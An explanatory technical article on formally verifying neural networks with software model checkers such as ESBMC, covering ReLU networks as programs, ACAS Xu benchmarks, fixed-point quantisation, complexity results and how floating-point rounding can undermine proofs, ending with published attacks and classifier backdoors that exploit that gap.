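# Formal verification of neural networks with program analysis and model-checking tools

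## Programs, networks and what it means to verify them

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its requirements on every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs that someone tries. The idea goes back at least to 1949, when Alan Turing proved by hand that a short routine for computing factorials always stops and returns the right number. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021), Turing proved a small lemma for each instruction and then combined the lemmas into a proof of the whole routine. Automatic tools now verify C code as complicated as device drivers.

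A neural network is a function with many numerical parameters, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Although nobody writes its logic line by line, a trained network runs as code like any other software, and Albarghouthi argues from this that decades of work on proving properties of programs should carry over. How much carries over depends on what kind of program a network is.

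### A network written out as a program

A feed-forward network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers that the previous layer produced, multiplies them by fixed weights, adds fixed constants (the biases) and applies a simple non-linear function to each result. In the notation of Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, layer i computes

V_i = ReLU(W_i · V_{i−1} + B_i),

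where W_i is the table of weights, B_i the list of biases, and ReLU(z) = max(0, z), applied to each entry separately. The last layer often omits the ReLU. Training chooses the weights and biases. Verification starts after training has finished, so for a verifier they are constants.

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and two ReLUs:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), y = h1 + h2.

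As code it comes to three lines:

```
s = x1 + x2;   if (s > 0) h1 = s; else h1 = 0;
d = x1 - x2;   if (d > 0) h2 = d; else h2 = 0;
y = h1 + h2;
```

The program for a larger ReLU network has more lines, but they still contain only additions, multiplications by constants, and one "if" per ReLU. It has no heap (memory that a program requests while it runs), no pointers, and no loop whose length depends on the data. An implementation will normally loop over the rows of a matrix, but the size of the matrix fixes the number of steps in advance. Even a recurrent network, which processes a sentence word by word and feeds its own output back in, loops only once per word, as Albarghouthi points out, so the length of the run is known before it begins. The order of the lines hardly matters either. For example, the program can compute h2 before h1 because neither depends on the other.

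Each "if" can go two ways. The record of which ReLUs are on and which are off for a given input is the activation pattern, and it corresponds to one path through the program. The small network has four patterns (a ReLU whose input is exactly zero counts as off):

| h1 | h2 | Inputs with this pattern | Example (x1, x2) | y at the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x1 + x2 > 0 and x1 − x2 > 0 | (0.5, 0) | 1 |
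| on | off | x1 + x2 > 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| off | on | x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 > 0 | (0, −0.5) | 0.5 |
| off | off | x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | (−0.5, 0) | 0 |

Within one activation pattern, every "if" has a known outcome, so the network computes an affine function (a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant). Verification is hard because a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2^n patterns, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 ReLUs.

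The property to prove about the small network is y ≤ 2.5. It is true because the maximum value of y is 2, reached for instance at x1 = 1, x2 = 0. Many verification methods overestimate the output, and one that overestimates this maximum by more than 0.5 cannot prove the property.

### Properties, counterexamples and verdicts

The claim about y is a safety property: for every input that satisfies a precondition, the output satisfies a postcondition. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, write the general form as

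x ∈ D_in ⟹ f(x) ∈ D_out.

In the example, D_in is the square where both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and D_out is the set of numbers up to 2.5. Networks are specified the same way as programs, by a set of allowed inputs and a set of allowed outputs. Albarghouthi writes network properties in almost the same notation that Tony Hoare introduced for programs in 1969, with the precondition before the code and the postcondition after it. In a C program, the postcondition is usually an assertion, a line that reports an error if its condition is false.

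A counterexample is a concrete input that satisfies the precondition and violates the postcondition. The property y ≤ 2.5 has no counterexample, but the stricter property y ≤ 1.5 is false because the input (1, 0) gives y = 2. Most verifiers search for a counterexample by combining the precondition with the negation of the postcondition and looking for an input that satisfies both. The answer "satisfiable" therefore means that the property fails, and "unsatisfiable" means that it holds.

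A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a tool that answers "unknown" to everything is sound. Completeness takes more computing time. Albarghouthi divides verification methods into constraint-based methods, which are complete, and abstraction-based methods, which are approximate and may fail to prove a true property. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a user who receives a "proved" verdict without supporting evidence has to trust the tool.

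The most studied property of networks is local robustness, which says that no input within a set distance of a given input changes the network's decision. For a classifier f, which gives each class a score and picks the highest, Manino and colleagues write it as

‖x − c‖ ≤ ε ⟹ argmax f(x) = argmax f(c),

where c is the given input, ε the permitted distance, and argmax the class with the highest score. This is the general form again. If distance means the largest change to any single pixel, D_in is a box around c, and D_out is the set of outputs in which c's class still comes first. One of Albarghouthi's examples uses a handwritten digit of 784 pixels, each between 0 and 1, and lets every pixel move by up to 0.1. The box then contains infinitely many images, and no amount of testing exhausts it.

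### ONNX and the ACAS Xu benchmark

Network verifiers usually read a network from an ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) file rather than from source code. ONNX is a common format that stores a trained network as a graph of operations on arrays of numbers. A second file, written in the language VNN-LIB, specifies the property to verify. ONNX leaves many details of how a machine should carry out the operations unspecified. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, found that its documentation defined convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in one sentence with no mathematics. A verifier therefore proves a fact about the ONNX graph, and the running code may differ from that graph.

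The oldest benchmark in the field, and still a standard one, is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first computed the right manoeuvre for each situation and stored the results in a lookup table, but the table took more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying size for certified aircraft hardware. Katz and colleagues describe the proposed replacement, a set of 45 small networks that approximate the table in under 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. The five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), there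 is one network for each combination of nine intervals for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and five possible previous advisories.

Katz and colleagues formulated ten properties for these networks. Under property 1, if the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away and much slower than the drone, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below 1,500. Under property 3, if the intruder is directly ahead and closing, the network never advises "clear of conflict". In 2017 their solver, Reluplex, needed about four and a half days of computing to prove property 1 for 41 of the networks, and timed out on the other four. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 186 pairs of network and property from the same benchmark, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT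 and Vibecheck, solved all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. They ran on graphics processors, so better hardware accounts for some of the speedup since 2017.

All of these properties concern a single pass through a network, but the system is meant to keep two aircraft apart over many successive advisories. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, found that the early prototype fails to do this even with perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight.

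### Four ways to verify ordinary software

Software verifiers combine several techniques, and a program with a loop shows what each contributes. Let n be a whole number from 0 to 10:

```
x = 0;
while (x < n) x = x + 2;
```

When the loop ends, x is never more than 10.

Bounded model checking, the core of tools such as CBMC and ESBMC, replaces the loop with a fixed number of copies of its body, each guarded by the loop's test. The tool then turns the unrolled program and the negated assertion into one logical formula and passes it to a solver. Any solution to the formula is a counterexample and includes the value of n that triggers the violation. In this program five copies cover every possible run, so finding no violation proves that the assertion holds. If n had no upper limit, no number of copies would be enough, and the result would hold only for runs up to the chosen depth.

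In abstract interpretation, the analyser runs the program on sets of values instead of single values, and describes each set by a simple shape that contains every value in the set and possibly others. With intervals as the shape, x starts at [0, 0]. The loop body runs only when x is below n, hence at most 9, so afterwards x is at most 11. The analyser repeats the pass until the interval stops growing, at [0, 11], which proves x ≤ 11. The tighter bound x ≤ 10 is also true, but the analyser cannot prove it because an interval cannot record that x is always even.

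Bounded model checkers rely on constraint solving. An SMT solver, for example, decides whether a formula over numbers, bit-vectors or other data has a solution. One part of the solver chooses among the formula's "or" branches, and another checks whether the arithmetic conditions chosen so far are consistent. The result can depend on the kind of number the formula ranges over. The conditions x < n, n ≤ 10 and x + 2 > 11 have no solution in whole numbers, but they do have one in real numbers, such as x = 9.5 and n = 10.

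Deductive proof is closest to what Turing did. A person supplies a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop and that each pass preserves, and a tool checks the reasoning. Here the invariant can be "x is even and x ≤ n + 1". Both parts hold at the start, because x is 0. If the body runs, x is at most n − 1, so adding 2 makes it at most n + 1 and keeps it even. Since n is at most 10, x is at most 11, and because x is even, it is at most 10. The proof of the invariant works for every n from 0 upwards, which none of the other techniques achieved on this program as described. The drawback is that someone has to find the invariant.

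### Undecidable programs, decidable networks

Software verification is undecidable in general, as Manino and colleagues note, so no algorithm can settle every property of every program. The difficulty arises from loops like the one above when neither their running time nor their memory is limited.

For a ReLU network over the real numbers, an algorithm can search for a counterexample by checking each activation pattern in turn. Within a fixed pattern, each ReLU reduces to a pair of linear conditions. If the precondition and the negated postcondition are also linear, the search within that pattern is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. There are finitely many patterns, so the algorithm always finishes. Katz and colleagues had argued that the problem is in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates that a computer can check quickly. They proposed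 the counterexample itself as the certificate, but a real number can need unlimited digits to write down, and they did not bound its length. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repaired the proof by using the activation pattern as the certificate, which takes only one bit per ReLU.

Deciding whether a property has a counterexample is also NP-complete, that is, as hard as anything in NP, by a translation from the logic problem 3-SAT. Sälzer and Lange showed that this remains true for networks with a single layer and a single output. All known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case. Proving that a property holds for all inputs is co-NP-complete, as Wurm (2026) explains in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*. Wurm traces the difficulty to the logic needed to describe a network. A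 formula that uses only addition, comparison and fixed coefficients can describe the whole network, at a length proportional to the network's size, and logicians have known since 1985 how hard such formulas are to decide. If the weights are uncertain rather than constant, the formula multiplies one unknown by another, and the problem moves into a class believed to be harder.

*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) studies ReLU networks only four neurons wide that run in a loop, with each output becoming the next input. The problem is to decide whether some starting point in a given region ever leads to a forbidden one. This is NP-complete if the number of rounds has a limit that is small relative to the size of the problem. With exponentially larger limits, it is complete for NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP. With no limit it is undecidable, because such a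 network can simulate any computer program. This suggests that verifying a single pass is decidable because it has no unbounded loop, not because of anything special about learned weights. The result also bears on controllers like ACAS Xu, which run repeatedly. Rounding makes verification harder in a different way. For networks that compute with small whole numbers, *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) shows that verification against bit-level properties is PSPACE-hard, which is probably harder than NP-complete.

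### Intended behaviour

Turing could prove the factorial routine correct because mathematics already defines the factorial. Albarghouthi calls this functional correctness, meaning that the program computes exactly the function it should. Image classifiers have no such definition because nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show a cat, which is why people train networks for the task. Verifiers can only state partial properties that should hold for any acceptable classifier. Robustness is the usual choice because it needs no definition of a cat. Cordeiro and colleagues add that a network cannot learn robustness from data alone, since the property covers inputs that are in no data set. Someone therefore has to specify it, just as with a program.

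ACAS Xu is easier to specify than an image classifier because its inputs are physical quantities and engineers can say what a sensible advisory would be. Even so, they can specify the wrong property. Property 2 required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and slow, and Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 networks. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory, and on reflection Katz and colleagues judged this acceptable. The verifier's result was correct, but the networks didn't need to satisfy the property. With image classifiers, the gap between the property verified and the behaviour wanted is wider. A classifier that gives the same wrong label to a photograph and every image near it is locally robust at that photograph, and a sound verifier can prove that it is.

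## Bounded model checking of a network's source code

The most direct way to verify a network as a program is to write it in C and run an unmodified software verifier, such as CBMC or ESBMC, on the code. The result applies to that specific code, including its order of operations and number format, and not just to the mathematical function it approximates.

### Writing the network and the property in C

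PyTorch and TensorFlow, the usual libraries for training networks, can give slightly different outputs for the same network on different machines. To avoid this, Manino and colleagues used onnx2c and keras2c, two converters intended for microcontrollers. These read ONNX files and Keras models, respectively, and produce plain C, with the weights in constant arrays and the layers as loops over those arrays. The converter has to set details that ONNX leaves open, such as the order in which a neuron adds its weighted inputs. Another converter could set them differently, so a proof about one C file does not necessarily hold for another.

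The property goes into a `main` function, the harness. It uses three functions that SV-COMP, the annual competition for software verifiers, defines for the purpose. `__VERIFIER_nondet_float()` returns an arbitrary floating-point number and stands for an unknown input. `__VERIFIER_assume(c)` discards every execution in which the condition c is false. `reach_error()` marks the forbidden outcome, and the verifier has to prove that no execution calls it. For the small network with two ReLUs and the property y ≤ 2.5, the file could look like this (without the declarations of the three functions):

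```
const float W[2][2] = {{1, 1}, {1, -1}};

float network(const float x[2]) {
    float y = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < 2; i++) {
        float s = 0;
        for (int j = 0; j < 2; j++)
            s = s + W[i][j] * x[j];
        float h = s > 0 ? s : 0;              /* ReLU */
        y = y + h;
    }
    return y;
}

int main() {
    float x[2];
    for (int j = 0; j < 2; j++) {
        x[j] = __VERIFIER_nondet_float();
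        __VERIFIER_assume(x[j] >= -1 && x[j] <= 1);
    }
    if (!(network(x) <= 2.5f)) reach_error();
    return 0;
}
```

Small mistakes in a harness can change the verdict. An arbitrary float may be NaN ("not a number"), and any `<=`, `>=`, `<` or `>` comparison with NaN is false. The assumption above therefore excludes NaN as an input, and the form `!(… <= 2.5f)` catches it as an output, which `… > 2.5f` would not. Contradictory assumptions are more dangerous. If the harness swapped the two limits and required x ≥ 1 and x ≤ −1, no execution would satisfy both, and the verifier would report the property as proved.

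SV-COMP also requires the whole program to be in one file, with no undefined behaviour (operations the C standard gives no meaning to, such as reading past the end of an array) and no dependence on a particular machine. Manino and colleagues automatically merge the harness, the network and any library code, run the GCC preprocessor to copy in the standard headers, remove compiler-specific annotations, and compile the result as a check.

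The same procedure works for existing benchmarks. The tool onnx2c translates the ONNX network into C, and the VNN-LIB property becomes a harness. But the translation can change the answer. Manino and colleagues took 208 properties that network verifiers had refuted and ran the counterexamples through the C code. For two properties, none of the counterexamples still worked, and the researchers dropped both properties from their benchmark.

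### From the C file to a formula

As Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) describe in *ESBMC*, ESBMC first rewrites the program so that every loop and branch becomes a jump. It then executes the program symbolically, using expressions such as x1 + x2 in place of numbers, and unrolls the loops. In the example, the two nested loops become four multiplications and two ReLUs.

A C variable can change its value, whereas a symbol in a formula has the same value throughout. ESBMC therefore gives each assignment its own variable, a format called static single assignment (SSA). The variable s receives six assignments during a run of the network, so it becomes six variables:

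```
s0 = 0
s1 = s0 + 1 * x1
s2 = s1 + 1 * x2
h1 = ite(s2 > 0, s2, 0)
y1 = 0 + h1
s3 = 0
s4 = s3 + 1 * x1
s5 = s4 + (-1) * x2
h2 = ite(s5 > 0, s5, 0)
y2 = y1 + h2
```

The term ite(c, a, b) means "a if c is true, otherwise b". It lets one formula contain both outcomes of a branch, so the tool does not have to build a separate formula for each activation pattern. After removing the multiplications by 1 and the additions of 0, and adding the precondition and the negated postcondition, the formula is

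−1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 ∧ −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
∧ s2 = x1 + x2 ∧ h1 = ite(s2 > 0, s2, 0)
∧ s5 = x1 − x2 ∧ h2 = ite(s5 > 0, s5, 0)
∧ y2 = h1 + h2 ∧ ¬(y2 ≤ 2.5).

This formula has no solution, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable". If both ReLUs are on, y2 is 2·x1, which is at most 2. If only one is on, y2 is the sum or difference of two numbers between −1 and 1, so it is again at most 2. If both are off, y2 is 0. Rounding can shift these values slightly, but by far less than the remaining margin of 0.5.

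With the stricter property y ≤ 1.5, the last condition becomes ¬(y2 ≤ 1.5), and the formula has solutions. The solver might return x1 = 1, x2 = 0, s2 = 1, h1 = 1, s5 = 1, h2 = 1, y2 = 2. Because every variable belongs to one assignment in the source, the tool can translate the solution back into a run of the program, line by line. A user can then compile the C file and run it on the two inputs to reproduce the failure.

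The formula must still define "+" and "≤" for the machine's numbers. One option is bit-blasting, which turns each number into its bits and each operation into a circuit of logic gates. The two inputs of the example then become 64 unknown bits. According to Dantas and colleagues, a single addition of 64-bit floating-point numbers expands into thousands of clauses. The alternative keeps each addition as one term and relies on an SMT solver with a theory of floating-point arithmetic to interpret it, including the rounding. Dantas and colleagues, who include ESBMC's lead developer, report that this encoding is faster and solves more of the SV-COMP programs.

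The choice of encoding is also the main historical difference between the two tools. CBMC originated at Carnegie Mellon University, and its standard configuration translates everything into propositional logic for a SAT solver, which handles only true-or-false variables. ESBMC grew out of the same code base in 2009, when Lucas Cordeiro and others replaced the propositional translation with one to SMT. It can now use any of six solvers. Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that CBMC is much more widely used in industry.

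Both tools can check more than the property in the harness. ESBMC automatically checks for out-of-bounds array reads, invalid pointers, divisions by zero and arithmetic overflow. These errors exist only in code, so a tool that reads an ONNX graph cannot find them.

### Loop bounds and k-induction

Sena, Bessa and colleagues (2019), in *Incremental Bounded Model Checking of Artificial Neural Networks in CUDA*, used a procedure that checks whether the unrolled program covers every possible run. For each bound k, starting at 1, it makes two queries. The first searches for a violation among executions that go round each loop at most k times. Any violation it finds is real. The second searches for an execution that needs more than k passes. If no such execution exists, the first query's failure to find a violation proves that there is none. Otherwise, the procedure increases k by one and repeats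 both queries.

In the example, k = 1 is too small. After one pass, j equals 1 and the test j < 2 is still true, so the first query discards every execution. Without the second query, this would look like a proof. At k = 2, all the loops have finished and the answer is final.

The procedure ends in the same way for any feed-forward network, because the matrix sizes fix the number of passes. The depth is therefore not a practical difficulty, but the size of the formula can be. An ACAS Xu network needs 13,000 multiplications for one output, and unrolling turns each into a separate term.

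The situation is different when the network sits inside a program that runs indefinitely. Suppose a controller stores the output of the small network and uses it one step later:

```
float stored = 0, used = 0;
while (1) {
    used = stored;
    stored = network(x);      /* new inputs between -1 and 1 */
    if (!(used <= 2.5f)) reach_error();
}
```

ESBMC offers k-induction for such loops, which cannot be fully unrolled. The base case is ordinary bounded model checking, which checks that the first k passes contain no violation. The inductive step assumes that the property holds in k consecutive states, starting from any state, and tries to prove it for the next one. If both succeed, the property holds on every pass.

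With k = 1, the inductive step fails. It can start from a state in which `used` is 0 and `stored` is 10, and in the next state `used` is 10. The program never reaches that starting state, but the assumption doesn't exclude it. With k = 2, the step succeeds because, by the second assumed state, the loop has overwritten `stored` with an output of the network, which is at most 2.5 by the property already proved. `used` takes this value in the next state.

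The other remedy is to supply the missing fact, here `stored` ≤ 2.5, after which k = 1 is enough. ESBMC can derive such facts by interval analysis. Dantas and colleagues say this let it prove up to 7% more programs correct with k-induction. They also describe using large language models to suggest loop invariants. ESBMC checks each suggestion before relying on it, so a wrong guess slows verification but does not affect soundness. Errors in ESBMC's implementation can affect soundness, and Manino and colleagues traced many false "safe" verdicts on network code in the 2022 and 2023 versions to a mistake in its k-induction.

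K-induction adds nothing for a single pass through a feed-forward network, since complete unrolling already gives a proof. It becomes useful for the control loop around the network.

### Changes made for networks

The steps so far (unrolling, SSA, translation to SMT and recovery of a counterexample) are the same for a network as for a device driver. In *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, Sena, Song and colleagues (2021) kept these steps and made their additions in the C source, before ESBMC runs.

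The first addition is fixed-point arithmetic. Small devices often store a network's numbers in fixed point because it needs less energy than floating point. In the format ⟨k, l⟩, k bits hold the sign and the whole part of a number, and l bits hold the fraction. In ⟨5, 3⟩, for example, 3.25 becomes 00011.010. C has no fixed-point type, so Sena and colleagues replace each addition and multiplication with a call to a function that reproduces the device's result, including its rounding and overflow.

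They illustrate the effect with the network

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(2·x1 − 3·x2) + ReLU(x1 + 4·x2)

and the requirement that f be at least 2.7 at the input (0.749, 0.498). In exact arithmetic the output is 2.745. With 6 bits for the fraction, the two inputs shrink to 47/64 and 31/64, the output falls to about 2.69, and the requirement fails. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic would have approved this network.

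The format also needs enough bits for the integer part, or sums will overflow. Sena and colleagues calculated the largest value that any neuron could produce and chose k to fit it. The largest value was 23.3 in one network, which needed 6 bits, and 53.9 in another, which needed 7.

A second addition concerns smooth activation functions. A ReLU is a single "if", but the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−u)) requires an exponential, which is very expensive for a solver. Sena and colleagues replace the function with a lookup table of precomputed values. If the table has N evenly spaced entries over an interval of length L, neighbouring entries are L/(N − 1) apart. If the function's slope never exceeds λ, the error is at most λL/(N − 1). To keep the error below ε, it is enough to choose

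N ≥ 1 + Lλ/ε.

The slope of the sigmoid is at most 1/4, and the function is practically constant outside the range from −20 to 20. A lookup table with an error of at most 0.01 therefore requires 1 + 40 × 0.25/0.01 = 1,001 entries.

This weakens the guarantee unless the deployed code uses the same table. The proof applies to the network with tables, and a deviation of 0.01 in one neuron can grow as it passes through the weights of later layers. Sena and colleagues accept that their method can therefore give wrong verdicts in either direction. They could have let each lookup return any value within ε of the entry, which would make proofs valid for the original function but cause some false alarms.

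The third addition is a set of bounds on intermediate values. Frama-C, an analysis platform for C, computes an interval for each variable from the precondition, and the intervals go back into the source as further assumptions. In the small network, s always lies between −2 and 2, so the extra line would be

```
__VERIFIER_assume(s >= -2 && s <= 2);
```

Every real execution satisfies this line, so it removes no counterexample. It saves the solver from deriving the bound. The solver is still needed because the intervals give each h the range 0 to 2 and therefore y the range 0 to 4, which is too wide to prove y ≤ 2.5. The verdict now depends on Frama-C as well as ESBMC, since an interval that is too narrow could hide a violation.

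*QNNVerifier* (Song, Manino and colleagues, 2021) packages these steps as an open-source tool. It converts an ONNX, Keras, TensorFlow or NNet model (NNet is a simple text format for fully connected networks) into C, and the user then adds the assumptions and assertions. Next, the tool inserts Frama-C's intervals, replaces the arithmetic and the activation functions, and runs ESBMC, optionally with k-induction. Its ready-made tables for sigmoid and tanh have an error of at most 0.002. The whole network must use the same number format.

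### Experiments from 2019 to 2021

The first experiments were slow. In 2019, Sena and colleagues used ESBMC-GPU, an extension of ESBMC, to verify neural networks written in CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming graphics processors. CUDA programs call Nvidia's closed libraries for matrix arithmetic and neural network layers, so the group had to write its own C versions of these routines and test them against the originals. The network in the experiments recognised vowels in images of 5 × 5 pixels. For 14 combinations of an image and a permitted distance, ESBMC-GPU searched for an image within that distance that the network would misclassify. The runs took between 1 and 63 hours, averaging about 19. The group ran the counterexamples in MATLAB and confirmed that all of them were genuine. DLV, a verifier built for neural networks, had by then found counterexamples for networks with 12 layers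 in 20 minutes or less. However, DLV used real arithmetic, whereas ESBMC-GPU modelled every bit.

For the 2021 study the group gave up on CUDA and verified single-threaded C. Besides a vowel network with layers of 25, 10, 4 and 5 neurons, it used a network that identifies three species of iris from four measurements, with layers of 4, 7 and 3. Each robustness property fixed a typical input and a region around it. There were 27 properties for the iris network and 25 for the vowel network, and Sena and colleagues checked each with 8, 16 and 32 bits, which makes 156 runs. They then changed one part of the setup at a time:

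| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Expression simplification off | No run finished within 128 GB of memory |
| Frama-C intervals on | Up to two orders of magnitude faster for true properties, no gain for false ones |
| ESBMC's own interval analysis on | Almost none, as it handled only whole-number variables |
| Slicing off (slicing removes code that cannot affect the assertion) | Slightly slower |
| Constant propagation off | None |
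| Incremental solving on (the solver keeps what it learned from earlier queries) | No speedup |
| Solver Z3 in place of Yices | Most runs did not finish |

Several techniques that help verify ordinary programs are of little use for neural networks. Constant propagation does little because a robustness property lets every input vary, and slicing removes little because almost every neuron contributes to the output. Simplification does help, because a network consists of long chains of multiplications and additions. ESBMC rearranges each chain into a balanced tree, which produces a smaller formula, so the order of additions in the source code made hardly any difference to verification time. This rearrangement is harmless in fixed-point arithmetic that wraps around on overflow, but in floating point it can change the result, which would partly defeat the purpose of verifying the actual code.

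The resolution of the lookup tables had a larger effect. With inputs rounded to two decimal places, all 156 runs finished, establishing 94 properties as true and 62 as false. With one decimal place, one of the true properties was reported as false. With three, all 62 searches for a counterexample ran out of resources, as did four of the proofs. The study adopted two decimal places and confirmed the counterexamples in MATLAB with the exact functions, but it had no comparable check for the proofs.

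Sena and colleagues also varied the number of bits from 6 to 32. Verification time rose with the number of bits up to about 15 and showed no general trend beyond that. Most verdicts settled once the iris network had 12 bits and the vowel network 14, but below that they could change erratically. One property of the iris network was true with 6 bits, false with 7, true with 8, false from 9 to 11 and true from 12 upwards. Another was false at every length from 8 to 31 bits and true at 32. With 6 bits, every property of the iris network was true, probably because the network barely reacted to its input and was therefore trivially robust. All 6 bits go to the whole part of a number, so inputs between 0 and 1 lose almost all their information.

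The largest networks in the study were the 45 ACAS Xu networks. ESBMC and Neurify, which propagates symbolic intervals, both proved property 1 for all 45, while Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, timed out on 13. Neurify was faster than ESBMC on most of the networks when it could use up to 22 processors, but slower on 24 when it had only one. Sena and colleagues concluded that their method was competitive with tools built for neural networks.

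The tools solved different problems, which weakens the comparison. Marabou and Neurify analysed the networks over real numbers, while ESBMC analysed a 32-bit fixed-point version with 28 bits for the integer part, to prevent overflow, and 4 for the fraction. Every weight in that version is a multiple of 1/16, so smaller weights can become zero. The proofs are valid for this coarse network, but they do not show that ESBMC could have verified the original as quickly. Both studies also switched off the checks for array bounds, pointers and division by zero in their command lines, which gave up some of the advantages of working on source code.

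### ESBMC and network code since 2021

According to Dantas and colleagues, ESBMC has since gained support for several more languages, including Python and Rust in 2024, and version 7.7 improved the verification of multithreaded programs in 2025. Their May 2026 list of input languages includes CUDA, supported since 2014, but not ONNX or programs that operate on tensors (the multi-dimensional arrays used in machine learning). Manino and colleagues likewise supply their networks to ESBMC as plain C. Their benchmark was added to SV-COMP in the 2026 edition.

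Most networks begin as Python programs, but ESBMC's Python support is not enough on its own to verify a PyTorch script. ESBMC infers the type of each expression and translates the program into the same internal form as C. Dantas and colleagues report that it found previously unknown bugs in the Python specification of the Ethereum blockchain, which performs its calculations in Python itself. A PyTorch script, however, mostly calls compiled libraries, which perform the multiplications and additions that a proof has to cover. To verify the script, someone would first have to write models of those libraries, as Sena and colleagues did for Nvidia's in 2019.

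## Real numbers in the proof, rounded numbers in the machine

Most network verifiers analyse a network as a function over the real numbers, but computers round the results of arithmetic. A proof about the real-valued function can therefore be correct even though the program that runs violates the proved property.

### Rounding and the order of additions

PyTorch and TensorFlow use 32-bit floating-point numbers by default, in a format defined by the IEEE 754 standard. Each number has a sign, an exponent and 24 significant binary digits, so the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. Between 8 and 16 the gap is 2^−20, about a millionth. Above 2^24 (16,777,216) the format cannot represent every whole number. After each operation, the hardware rounds the exact result to the nearest number in the format. If two are equally near, it rounds to the one whose last binary digit is 0.

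As a result, the order of additions matters. With a = 2^24, b = 1 and c = −2^24,

(a + b) + c = 0 because 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24, but a + (b + c) = 1 because no step needs rounding.

In 64-bit arithmetic, both orders give 1.

A single neuron may add hundreds of terms, in an order that ONNX leaves open. Cordeiro and colleagues list several ways the order can change: graphics processors add terms in parallel, some runtimes choose among convolution algorithms according to the workload, and others merge neighbouring layers to save time. One ONNX file therefore corresponds to many slightly different floating-point functions. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version of the property language that at least lets a user declare the numeric types.

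### SoftSign in 32-bit arithmetic

SoftSign, a cheap substitute for the sigmoid, is the function x/(|x| + 1). Over the real numbers it never decreases. For positive x it equals 1 − 1/(x + 1), which grows with x, and its graph for negative x is the same curve turned through 180 degrees. Manino and colleagues show that the 32-bit version does decrease, for example between 15 and 15.00000286, which is exactly 15 + 3·2^−20:

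| Step | x = 15 | x = 15 + 3·2^−20 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact x + 1 | 16 | 16 + 3·2^−20 |
| Rounded x + 1 | 16 | 16 + 4·2^−20 |
| x divided by the rounded sum | 0.9375 | about 0.9375 − 0.75·2^−24 |
| Rounded quotient | 0.9375 | 0.9375 − 2^−24, about 0.93749994 |

The error starts in the addition. At 16 the gap between neighbouring numbers doubles to 2^−19, so the exact sum in the right-hand column lies halfway between two of them, and the tie rule rounds it up. As a result, the denominator grows by four units of 2^−20 while the numerator grows by only three. The true value of SoftSign rises by about 10^−8 between the two inputs, which is too little to offset the extra unit in the denominator.

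A drop of 0.00000006 from rounding is harmless by itself, but in a whole network such errors pass through later layers. A proof over the real numbers doesn't show whether they ever change a decision.

### Attacks on proofs about real numbers

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that an adversary could exploit the difference between real and rounded arithmetic. Jia and Rinard used MIPVerify, a complete verifier that translates local robustness into an optimisation problem and passes it to a commercial solver. They took images that MIPVerify had proved robust and dimmed them until the proof only just succeeded. Close to this limit, rounding errors in the solver or the network can decide the outcome, so they searched there for images that the running network misclassified.

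The researchers tried 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations of convolution in PyTorch, 320 cases in all, and succeeded in 82. Every implementation failed in some cases. Winograd's algorithm, which saves time but makes larger rounding errors, did worst, failing in 32 of its 64 cases. Matrix multiplication on a graphics processor failed in 8. The researchers had moved each image to the edge of what MIPVerify could prove, so these are not error rates for ordinary photographs.

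Jia and Rinard reject the idea of leaving a margin for error, such as proving robustness at distance 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, because nobody has shown that the margin is larger than the error, and a network can magnify small errors by scaling its scores. Incomplete verifiers have an unintended margin because they overestimate the range of outputs. One of them, CROWN, proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the dimmed ones. However, it gave a wrong proof for a network that the researchers had built to make it fail.

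Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's output in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed network can produce. To test for practical soundness, they added neurons to a digit classifier whose sums, like the one with 2^24 above, depend on the precision or the order of additions. An unexpected sum activates a backdoor that changes the predicted digit. The altered networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly with the backdoor inactive and 0.11% with it active. Changing the number of images processed at once could alone activate it. In PyTorch on a graphics processor, one network scored 0.11% with single images and 98.11% with batches of ten.

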